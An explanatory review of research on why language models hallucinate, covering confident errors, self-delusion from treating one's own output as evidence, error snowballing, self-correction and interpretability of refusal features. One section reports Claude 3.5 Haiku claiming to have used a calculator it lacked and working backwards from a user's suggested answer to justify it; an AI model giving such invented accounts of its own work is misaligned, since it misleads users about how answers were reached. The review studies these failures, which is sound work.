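A model may be confident of a wrong answer because it never learned the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) excluded these cases and looked for confident errors on questions that the model could answer. As in Simhi's 2024 study of ignorance and error, a model counted as knowing an answer only if it was right in all six attempts with a neutral prompt. The researchers then changed the prompt. In one version, the question followed a childlike request for help with a school project. In another, it followed a misspelled story about two students, which said that barely passing would be enough.

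An error counted as confident if the model's certainty passed the threshold that best separated its wrong answers from its right ones. The three measures of certainty were token probability, the gap in probability between the two likeliest tokens, and semantic entropy. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were confident, depending on the model and the measure.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the test with more natural prompts and got a similar range, 9% to 43%. Since models made errors on only about 4% to 14% of the questions they had reliably answered, confident errors affected roughly 6% of those questions at most. These errors recurred across prompts more than chance would predict. When confidence was measured by token probability, Mistral's confident errors on Natural Questions under different prompts overlapped by 41%, against 14% for random selections of its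 errors.

*HACK* criticises earlier work on confident errors, including that of Xu and colleagues, for possibly confusing confidence with a lack of knowledge. It sorts errors by the model's confidence and whether it has the relevant knowledge. When the model has the knowledge, a confident error is "certainty misalignment" and an unconfident one is "hesitation". When it lacks the knowledge, a confident error is an "uninformed guess" and an unconfident one is "informed hedging".

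Simhi and colleagues used steering to test the distinction between errors a model makes despite knowing the answer and other errors. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal signals while it runs, here calculated from the average difference between its signals for correct and wrong answers. It supplies no facts, so it should help only if the model already has them. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowing the answer and 5% to 7% of the others. Most errors of both kinds remained, but the gap appeared in all three models and with all four types of prompt.

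Confidence affected which remedies worked. Methods that withhold uncertain answers did well on errors in general but badly on confident ones. Prompts that asked the model to reflect did worst on confident errors. Classifiers trained on the model's internal state did better, and improved further when the researchers added more confident errors to the training examples.

These errors are harder to compare to clinical delusions. A model that confidently names the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal after one prompt, but reliably names the polar bear after another, doesn't have a fixed false belief. The error is much closer to the Moses illusion. Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion, and Xu and colleagues would call it a delusion if the model's confidence passed their threshold.

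### Three vocabularies for two measurements

The disagreements between Kim, Farquhar and Xu come from two measurable things: how consistently a model answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and whether it ever gives the right answer when the question is reworded.

The table applies the three schemes to four wrong answers about the capital of Australia. It assumes that the model never expresses uncertainty and that Xu's measure of confidence is consistency. "Scattered" means the answers vary among Sydney, Melbourne and Perth.

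| Repeated answers | Right after rewording? | Kim and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Sydney | Yes | Semantic illusion | Not a confabulation | Delusion |
| Always Sydney | No | Confabulation | Not a confabulation | Delusion |
| Scattered | Yes | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Hallucination |
| Scattered | No | Confabulation | Confabulation | Hallucination |

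If a model always answers "Sydney" and rewording the question never corrects it, the error is a confabulation under Kim's definition and a delusion under Xu's, but Farquhar's definition of confabulation excludes it. Kim's labels depend only on whether rewording the question corrects the error, while Farquhar's and Xu's depend only on whether the model gives the same answer when the question is repeated. Farquhar and Xu divide the errors at nearly the same place, but Farquhar's term covers errors that vary and Xu's covers errors that stay the same. Xu's column could change completely if confidence were measured differently, such as by a percentage the model states.

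The two measurements seem to capture different things. If the errors that survive rewording were mostly stable, methods that look for uncertainty should give them lower suspicion scores than the errors that rewording can correct. Kim and colleagues found no sign of this. On a scale from 0 to 1, seven such methods gave an average score of 0.54 to confabulations, which survive rewording, and 0.43 to semantic illusions, which rewording can correct. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", both averaged 0.42. This is weak evidence, because the methods varied widely and only some of them compare repeated answers.

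Both measurements are also matters of degree. Althoubi measured agreement among a model's wrong answers to one question as the probability that two of them, picked at random, are the same:

*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ is the number that give answer *a*. If a model answers "Sydney" four times and "Melbourne" once, *C* is 0.6. Turning on reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons, which covered two Qwen3 models and five sets of questions. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

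Reasoning can therefore turn what Farquhar calls a confabulation into what Xu calls a delusion, even though the model's parameters, and so its stored knowledge, stay the same. The number of persistent errors does not necessarily rise, because the models also made fewer errors when they reasoned.

Knowledge looks more sharply divided in *HACK*. In six attempts with one neutral prompt, the models were always right or always wrong on about 95% of the questions. That resembles the zone of rarity Kendell and Jablensky require. But five of the attempts used a fairly low temperature of 0.5 and the sixth used no random sampling, so the answers were bound to agree more than usual. Kim and colleagues also changed the wording and found many questions that models got right only occasionally.

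The two measurements are more useful than the labels to someone trying to fix an error. If the model repeats the same wrong answer, asking again won't reveal the error, so they have to check it against a document or another model. If rewording the question sometimes produces the right answer, a better prompt may be enough. A reader can't learn either fact from the word "confabulation" without knowing whose definition the writer is using.

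## Models that treat their own output as evidence

Xu and colleagues call a wrong answer a delusion if the model is confident enough in it, whatever caused the error. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, had already used the word for errors caused by a program treating its own choice of action as evidence about the world.

### A prize, a frog and an expert

Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A program learns from records of the expert's games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

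The program can predict the expert's games well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

Suppose the program now plays in the expert's place. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it learns from this choice as it would from the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(prize in box 1 | chose box 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

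The 1 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were there, and the 0 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 2. The program now assigns a probability of 1 to winning, and would do the same if it had picked box 2, but it wins half the time.

Ortega and colleagues correct the mistake with the do-operator, a tool from the mathematics of cause and effect. Writing do(*x*) means that someone set *x* from outside, so *x* reveals nothing about its usual causes. For example, seeing people in the street with umbrellas is evidence of rain, but handing out umbrellas is not. Handing them out still has effects, since people will stay drier if it does rain. In the game, the do-operator cuts the link between the prize's location and the choice, but keeps the link between the choice and what the player finds:

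*P*(win | do(choose box 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

Here 1 is the probability of finding the prize in box 1 if it is there, and 0 is the probability of finding it in box 1 if it is in box 2.

The first calculation also leaves the program unable to learn from a loss. It gives the frog a probability of zero, so if the frog appears, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero. With the do-operator, the program would conclude that the prize is in the other box.

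The mistake depends on hidden information. If the program could see what the expert saw, the two calculations would agree.

### Losses that strengthen a false belief

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A fairly good expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A program that imitates the expert without knowing which arm is best can count its own pulls as evidence or treat them as interventions. The table, calculated from these figures, shows how one pull changes the odds that the pulled arm, rather than any one other arm, is the best.

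| Result of the pull | Own choice counted as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Multiplied by 18 | Multiplied by 3 |
| Loss | Multiplied by 2 | Divided by 3 |

The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so a pull is stronger evidence for an arm than a loss is against it. A program that counts its own choices as evidence therefore becomes more confident in an arm each time it pulls it and loses. In one of three runs, such a program chose the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 pulls, although it won only five times in total. In another, it also pulled mostly a wrong arm. In all three runs where the program treated its choices as interventions instead, it was pulling mainly the best arm by the end.

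This resembles a clinical delusion more than high confidence alone does, because the false belief survives contrary evidence and even grows stronger. But stronger evidence could still outweigh the model's choice, as a loss would if the best arm paid out 95% of the time.

### A padlock and a made-up author

A language model can make the same mistake with words. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a model is asked who wrote a research paper. The model lacks this information and guesses "Maxwell". That name is now part of the text the model uses to predict the next token. In its training data, people who named an author usually knew who the author was, so the model continues as if Maxwell had written the paper.

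Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when the prompt contains most of what an expert would know. If the user had pasted in the paper's title page, the model would have had little to guess.

To measure the effect, Douglas and colleagues built a game in which a player opens a lock by flipping 15 switches, one at a time, to match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game and the last five were random. They trained a small transformer on games played by experts who knew the whole code, so the lock always opened soon after the expert set the last switches. When the model played, it set the first ten switches correctly, guessed the other five and predicted that the lock would open.

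The researchers scored this false expectation by comparing the model's prediction about the lock with the true probabilities. A score of zero would mean no delusion. They then trained the model further on its own games, labelling each game a failure if the lock had stayed shut.

| Model | Delusion score | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Then trained on its own games | 0.18 | 17.1% |

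The extra training made the model much better at predicting whether it had opened the lock, but barely better at opening it. This is good evidence that the false expectation and the missing code are separate problems. Douglas and colleagues also argue that a larger model, or more games played by experts, would not remove the false expectation, because expecting success is a correct inference about experts. They did not test full-scale language models.

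Developers do train chatbots on their own replies, using ratings from people, and Douglas and colleagues think this should reduce self-delusion. In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, a philosophical paper on the same theory, Esanu replies that such training doesn't address the underlying confusion between what a model does and what it observes. The padlock result suggests that much depends on how accurate the ratings are. Every failed game had a correct label, but a rater who has never heard of the research paper might approve of "Maxwell".

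### Defending an early mistake

Zhang, Press and colleagues found that chatbots would support a wrong answer with further false statements. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), they tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", before working anything out. GPT-4, for instance, wrongly denied that 9,677 is prime, then claimed that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

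Zhang and colleagues took the false claims from such explanations and asked the same model about them in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its claims as false and GPT-4 87%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the check included only false claims, so a model inclined to say "no" would have scored well. Asking the models to think step by step prevented most of the wrong answers. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim of this kind.

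Errors also accumulate in longer answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked successive claims by Qwen3 models of different sizes. The smallest model was 1.08 times as likely to make a false claim after a false one as after a true one, while the 8B model was 1.71 times as likely. The 8B model was still much more accurate. After a true claim, its next claim was false 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. The ratios imply that after a false claim, these rates rose to about 50% for the 8B model and 80% for the smallest.

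False claims could cluster simply because some subjects are harder. Chakrabarti compared only answers that contained both true and false claims, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the hard parts of an answer may occur close together. In an experiment, adjusting the model's token probabilities just after a false claim prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that would have followed. But the adjustment relied on a stronger model, whose knowledge may explain some of the benefit. Semantic entropy was also about 30% lower for the later errors in a series than for the first, so the later ones are harder to detect.

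### Does it matter who made the mistake?

None of this shows that a model's own statements have a special effect. *PHRBench* (2026) added either a true or a false statement to science and coding questions. The false statements lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 18 models, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven models took a science test, and more than three-quarters of their wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the conversation, either the user's or the assistant's.

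Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared the two sources directly by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own error / accuracy after user's error).

Many of the 14 models tested, none of which reason before answering, would correct a user who wrote that 1 + 1 = 3 but would not correct the same statement in their own reply. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models.

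These models distinguish their own words from anyone else's and treat their own as more reliable. This complicates the theory, because Ortega and colleagues describe a model that can't make that distinction. The theory can still explain the result if replies in the training data were usually correct, because text in the model's own turn would then look like an expert's work. Tsui's analysis of training data supports something similar, since most of the collections used for ordinary chatbots contained almost no examples of a reply correcting itself.

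Part of the blind spot may also arise because a model can end its reply after writing "The answer is 3", whereas a user's message requires a response. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the blind spot, although the error was still in the model's own turn. Many of these models could therefore correct errors in their own output, but had stopped writing before doing so.

The effect is also much smaller for natural errors. When Tsui presented models with their own real mistakes as if a user had made them, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors they could have caught, because they may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

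### Reasoning models

Models that reason before answering seem largely unaffected by errors in their earlier replies. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. They replaced some of the earlier totals with wrong ones. The next answer counted as correct if the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Models that did not reason first, even very large ones, added less accurately the more errors their history contained. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong.

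The ordinary models' failure differs slightly from the one Ortega and colleagues describe. A wrong total is no reason to get the next addition wrong, but if careless writers tend to stay careless, a history full of errors makes another error more likely. The hidden fact the model infers would then be the writer's competence rather than the answer to the question.

Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning models didn't refer back to their earlier totals. The models may have avoided the problem by ignoring their history, which is harder to do within a single chain of reasoning, where every early step remains in view. The evidence from single chains of reasoning is mixed.

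- **Recovery from planted thoughts:** *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that large models could identify irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. In 29 of 30 failures, the model did re-examine its work, but never noticed that it was answering the wrong question.
- **Growing confidence in a guess:** In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b declined to answer a question after brief reasoning. With longer reasoning, it moved from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure, and such repeated guesses often came with invented details.
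- **Facts that the model gets right elsewhere:** Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, traced wrong answers by two small Qwen3 models to the step that went wrong. In nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination, the model gave the right fact when asked about it separately. That shows interference from the surrounding text, or sometimes just a luckier second attempt, but not necessarily an earlier mistake.
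- **Successful recovery:** *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on some tests that reward step-by-step work. On a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often.

Tsui's results are mixed too. The blind spot was small in most reasoning models and slightly negative in some. But one 8B reasoning model fixed 90.6% of very simple errors when they came from the user and 46.2% when they were its own. Together, these studies show that reasoning doesn't guarantee recovery. They don't measure how often current systems fail, because most of them used models well behind the best ones of late 2026.

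### The brain's copy of its own commands

Ortega and colleagues compare the do-operator with the efference copy, or corollary discharge, which is a copy of a muscle command that the brain sends to the areas that process sensation. Those areas can then discount the effects of the person's own movement, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

Clinicians have used a failure of this system to explain two symptoms. If the brain doesn't mark inner speech as its own, a person might hear it as someone else's voice, which is a hallucination. If it doesn't mark a movement as its own, a person might believe that an outside force is moving their arm, which psychiatrists call a delusion of control. Both explanations are still hypotheses. But since the same kind of failure could produce either symptom, comparing a language model's errors to it gives no reason to prefer "hallucination" or "delusion".

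The comparison is better than most. A program that treats its own guess as an expert's choice has, in a sense, attributed its action to someone else. Chatbots differ in that their input marks which words are theirs. This marker seems to make a model less likely to question its own words, whereas the efference copy helps the brain discount its own actions. When Tsui shifted the internal signals of two models towards their state when reading a user's words, the models generally corrected more of their own errors.

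### How well the label works

Nobody can recognise self-delusion from an answer alone, because a model that keeps naming Maxwell may have guessed once and stuck to it, or may have learned the name from a bad source. To tell which, researchers have to remove the first mention, or attribute it to someone else, and see what changes. Such an experiment can be very reliable, since judges only have to decide whether the final answer is right. In Tsui's comparison, three AI judges agreed on this for 95.0% of 238 answers.

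The definition names a cause, which the padlock experiment produced and then mostly removed. In language models, there is good evidence that earlier output causes later errors, but weaker evidence that it does so in the way Ortega and colleagues describe. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) put a "yes" or "no" in a model's previous reply and measured how this shifted its answer to a different question. Blocking one internal signal removed at least 86% of the shift. In 16 of 19 models, it left unchanged at least 90% of answers to questions asked on their own. The influence of earlier answers is therefore largely separate from whatever produces an answer in the first place. Chakrabarti's results also suggest this, since larger models made fewer new errors while the relative effect of a previous error grew. The two studies don't show a full double dissociation, because they measured different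 things and the larger models also made fewer errors after a false claim.

Besides defining self-delusion, the theory implies that making a model larger won't be enough to remove it, which fits what Sinha and Chakrabarti found. It also implies that self-delusion should shrink as the prompt reveals more of what an expert would know. Researchers could test this by planting the same incorrect author name in a model's reply and varying how much of the paper the user supplies.

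These errors also have distinctive remedies. Removing earlier answers from the conversation helped the ordinary models in Sinha and colleagues' test, while asking them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its output in a separate session, where the text no longer appears as its own. Neither remedy would prevent the first mistake, since a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital may well do so again in a new session. Deleting the history can also remove useful evidence, such as a user's corrections. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that accepts a customer's correction that the menu is tacos, but goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. This chatbot should discount its own statements about cheeseburgers but keep the customer's correction.

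## What has been found inside models when they invent facts

Treating its own guess as evidence may explain why a model keeps naming Maxwell, but it doesn't explain why the model named anyone instead of saying it didn't know who wrote the paper. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal signals of one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to look for what makes a model answer or decline. Studies like this apply the cause test more directly than classifying answers without looking inside the model, because researchers can change a signal and see whether the error goes away.

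### When Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer

The Anthropic researchers trained a second network to break Haiku's internal signals into features, which are patterns of activity that each tend to appear with one idea, such as basketball or a familiar name. They then traced how features strengthened or weakened one another on particular prompts.

One test used the name Michael Batkin, which the model had no information about. When the researchers left out the formatting that marks a chat and gave Haiku only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. This is a reasonable prediction, since such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. When asked in a chat which sport he plays, Haiku apologised and said that it could find no record of him. Features related to sport still made it more likely to name one, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger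 effect.

The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default when Haiku begins a reply in a chat, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. The name Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku then answers "Basketball".

To test this explanation, the researchers changed the known-answer features directly.

| Request | Usual reply | Change to known-answer features | New reply |
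|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Increase | An apparently random sport |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Decrease | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Increase | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he didn't write | Decrease | Declines |

The last row is the most informative because Haiku made this error without any interference. It credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous image-recognition paper that other people wrote. His name activated some of the known-answer features, more weakly than Michael Jordan's did but enough to suppress the default, so Haiku answered although it had no right answer ready. A famous paper in Karpathy's field was then a sensible guess.

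The explanation is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their natural levels to get these effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not stop Haiku from naming Jordan's sport. They also examined only a few prompts.

Haiku can also invent things in ways unrelated to names. One problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, Haiku worked backwards from it. Multiplying the cosine by 5 would give the final answer, so Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, its working changed to match. An invented paper and an invented cosine can therefore have different immediate causes within one model.

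### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in three open models (two versions of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B). They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got everything wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

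They scored each feature by how well it separated the two groups:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that responds to 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The best features distinguished known from unknown names across all four types. One responded to real names such as "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to invented ones such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

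Ferrando and colleagues then used these features to steer the models. Adding the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it declined far fewer when they altered its parameters so that no component could produce the feature. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent details about a nonexistent basketball player. The effects were weaker in the other two models. As in the Anthropic study, the additions were large, around twice the size of the original signal.

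The unknown-name feature can interfere with recall as well as influence whether the model declines to answer. Some attention heads retrieve facts about a name for use in the answer. When the researchers strengthened the feature, those heads attended less to the name, even if it was familiar.

The model may also have stored facts about the names it treats as unknown. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from obscure ones. But it could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from popular pages and only 63.3% of those from obscure ones. A feature for unfamiliar names might therefore reflect how easily a model can recall facts about them, rather than whether it has stored any.

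Recognising a name is also a poor guide to whether the model can answer a particular question, as the Karpathy example shows. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature, active just before the answer, that predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It also responded to text about things nobody knows yet, such as the cause of a fire under investigation. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports similar signals that predict, before the model answers, whether it will recall a particular fact correctly. Models may therefore have some of the information they need to avoid errors like Haiku's, but not use it.

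### Wrong answers that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied the difference between familiar and unfamiliar names on a larger scale in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model that has never learned about Brenda Johnston might say she was born in Portland, which is little more than a guess. If it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is relying on a strong and real association between him and the city, but not one about his birthplace.

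Researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each error, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its probabilities for the next word changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated". Otherwise, they called it "unassociated". Llama produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

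The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from Llama's correct answers, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

By these measures, associated errors look much more like correct answers than like other errors. Part of this difference comes from the sorting itself, because the researchers grouped errors by how much the model relied on attention to the name. They acknowledge this and point out that disrupting other parts of the calculation gave the same pattern.

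Unassociated errors may be easy to detect largely because a detector can recognise obscure subjects. A count of page views did nearly as well as the model's internal state. Among the least-viewed subjects, 94% of Llama's completions were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. Among the most-viewed, the shares were 34% and 14%. There is also no evidence of a natural gap between the two kinds of error. The cutoff is an average on a continuous scale, and some correct answers must fall below it too.

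Cheang and colleagues also tried to train Llama to decline to answer. They gave it 1,000 errors of one kind, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers to keep. They then tested it on 200 new examples of each kind.

| Errors used in training | Unassociated errors declined | Associated errors declined |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% |

Each version of the training worked best on its own kind of error, which resembles a double dissociation. However, the model trained on unassociated errors also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it treated associated errors no differently from correct answers. The result for the model trained on associated errors rests on a difference of 9.5 percentage points, barely enough to rule out chance with 200 examples of each kind. This is good evidence that training a model to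 refuse unassociated errors doesn't teach it to refuse associated ones, but much weaker evidence of the reverse.

### Facts that a model has but doesn't use

A model that makes an associated error may or may not know the right answer. Llama might connect Obama with Chicago because it never learned his birthplace, or it might know the birthplace and still answer Chicago. In a 2024 study, Simhi and colleagues looked for signs of this difference inside models. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal states to distinguish correct answers, errors on questions the model could reliably answer, and errors on questions it never answered correctly.

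The classifier was right about 50% of the time when the errors came from mild prompts, and 60% to 70% of the time when the prompt contained wrong answers to other questions. Guessing would give 33%. These figures alone aren't enough to conclude that misusing a known fact involves a distinct internal state, because a classifier that recognised ignorance perfectly but guessed between the other two groups would be right 67% of the time if the groups were equal in size. Stronger evidence comes from classifiers trained only to tell correct answers from errors on known questions, which also did better than chance. When the researchers trained one on prompts with wrong answers and tested it on errors caused by the story about two students, its accuracy fell by only about five percentage points on average. Errors produced by quite different prompts therefore seem to have something in common internally.

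The errors also depended heavily on the model. The sets of questions that any two models could reliably answer overlapped by about 60% to 80%, depending on the dataset. Among questions that both could answer, the sets they got wrong after a change of prompt overlapped by only 10% to 36%. If confusing questions were the main cause of these errors, the models would probably share more of them.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found evidence that models can internally favour a right answer that they seldom give. They trained a classifier to judge whether an answer was correct from the model's internal state at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For each question, they collected 30 answers from the model and picked the one the classifier rated highest. On trivia questions where Mistral 7B usually gave a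 wrong answer but sometimes the right one, this improved accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points. The model's internal state therefore contained information about which answer was right, but the model may not be able to use it unaided, because the classifier had learned from answers that people or programs had marked.

Orgad and colleagues also tried to predict how the 30 answers would vary from the model's internal state for one answer. Their predictions were fairly good for questions that produced more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but weaker for questions on which the model mostly repeated one wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). This fits the finding by Cheang and colleagues that some errors closely resemble correct recall, and semantic entropy fails on much the same errors.

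Later work also distinguishes between facts a model lacks and facts it has but doesn't use. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes tests in which models take a shortcut to a wrong conclusion, even though they can state the relevant facts when asked for them separately. The steering experiments in *HACK* also support this distinction. Adjusting internal signals corrected more errors on questions the models could answer than on others.

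### Using one detector on different errors

If a detector trained on one kind of error fails on another, the two may have separate causes. Orgad and colleagues tested this with ten tasks, including trivia, arithmetic, common-sense puzzles and judging the tone of film reviews. Their detectors worked well on the tasks they were trained on. Those for the assistant version of Mistral scored 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on arithmetic.

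Most detectors also scored above 0.5 on tasks they had not been trained for, but they rarely did better than a score calculated from the model's token probabilities alone. They may have been picking up little more than the model's ordinary confidence, rather than a general internal signal of truth. The scoring was also generous, because it counted a detector as a success even if it ranked the answers backwards on a new task. Detectors did transfer between some similar tasks, such as different tests of factual recall. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals related to truth, each tied to a particular skill.

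The failures are limited evidence about what causes the errors, because tasks differ in subject, format and answer length, and a detector can learn any of these differences instead of the error. A model might make errors on a film review and an arithmetic problem through the same fault but represent them differently. It is better to compare different kinds of error on one task, as Cheang and colleagues did.

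Successful transfer can also be misleading. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), detectors trained on RAGTruth, the collection of answers based on supplied texts, scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering from another collection. These detectors read the internal states of an observer, a second model that processes the finished answer. They must therefore be detecting something visible in the text, and their success does not show what went wrong in the model that wrote it.

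In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) report that a single direction in the internal signals of three models accounted for nearly all of the difference between sound and hallucinated examples. When they removed it, detection fell to chance. However, the experiment used carefully paired examples, and a single direction can separate two groups even if one of them contains several kinds of error, so the result does not establish that all hallucinations share one mechanism.

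Kim and colleagues compared kinds of error on the same questions. Methods that used internal signals were better at detecting errors that persisted through every rewording of the question than errors that some rewording corrected. We would expect this if the persistent errors included more questions about unfamiliar subjects. But only four methods used internal signals, and two of those also used other evidence.

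### Training that rewards guessing

The strongest argument for a common cause is based on how developers train and test models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model invents facts because its first stage of training makes some errors unavoidable and later stages reward it for guessing.

The first part of the argument compares writing a true statement with judging whether a statement is true. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will sometimes write false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that

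error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate at judging statements) − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

In the simplest version, *V* is the number of valid statements, *E* is the number of plausible false ones, and *δ* measures how poorly calibrated the model is at one particular probability. For birthdays, *V*/*E* is only 1/364, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Ordinary training on text keeps *δ* small. If the model can't tell correct birthdays from wrong ones better than chance, its error rate must be close to 100%.

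A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only by seeing it. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data can be used to estimate how many the model has never seen. If that share is 20%, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all its training data are true. A model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know", but its output would then poorly match the text it was trained to imitate.

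Later training could teach the model to decline in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage declining, since nine of the ten popular ones they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model taking a 100-question test is certain of 60 answers, all correct, and has a 20% chance of being right on each of the other 40.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with 3 points off per error |
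|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 68 | 32 | 68 | −28 |
| Decline when unsure | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

With no penalty, the model that makes 32 false statements gets the higher score. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A guess is then worth making only if its chance of being right is greater than *t*. The three-point penalty in the table corresponds to *t* = 0.75. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

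Internal evidence also points to a shared tendency. *H-Neurons* (2025) links hallucination to the activity of certain neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers. Amplifying these neurons made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, flatter the user and comply with harmful instructions. The neurons seem to originate in the first stage of training. A general tendency to comply may therefore contribute to errors that look unrelated.

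### A shared incentive and separate faults

These findings don't conflict with the evidence for different internal faults. Exam scoring can explain why two students both answer every question, since a blank earns nothing, but it doesn't explain their mistakes. One may never have read the chapter, while the other may have read it but confused two kings.

Kalai and colleagues list several causes of error, and not all of them are mainly a matter of missing facts. A model can get a birthday wrong because it lacks the fact and birthdays have no pattern to learn. It can also learn falsehoods from false claims in its training data, or miscount letters because it uses the wrong method. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, but a reasoning model from the same company spelled out the word and counted correctly.

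The incentive and the faults are also compatible explanations in Haiku. Its first stage of training made pickleball a natural continuation. Later training made Haiku decline by default, but a familiar name can suppress that default when it shouldn't.

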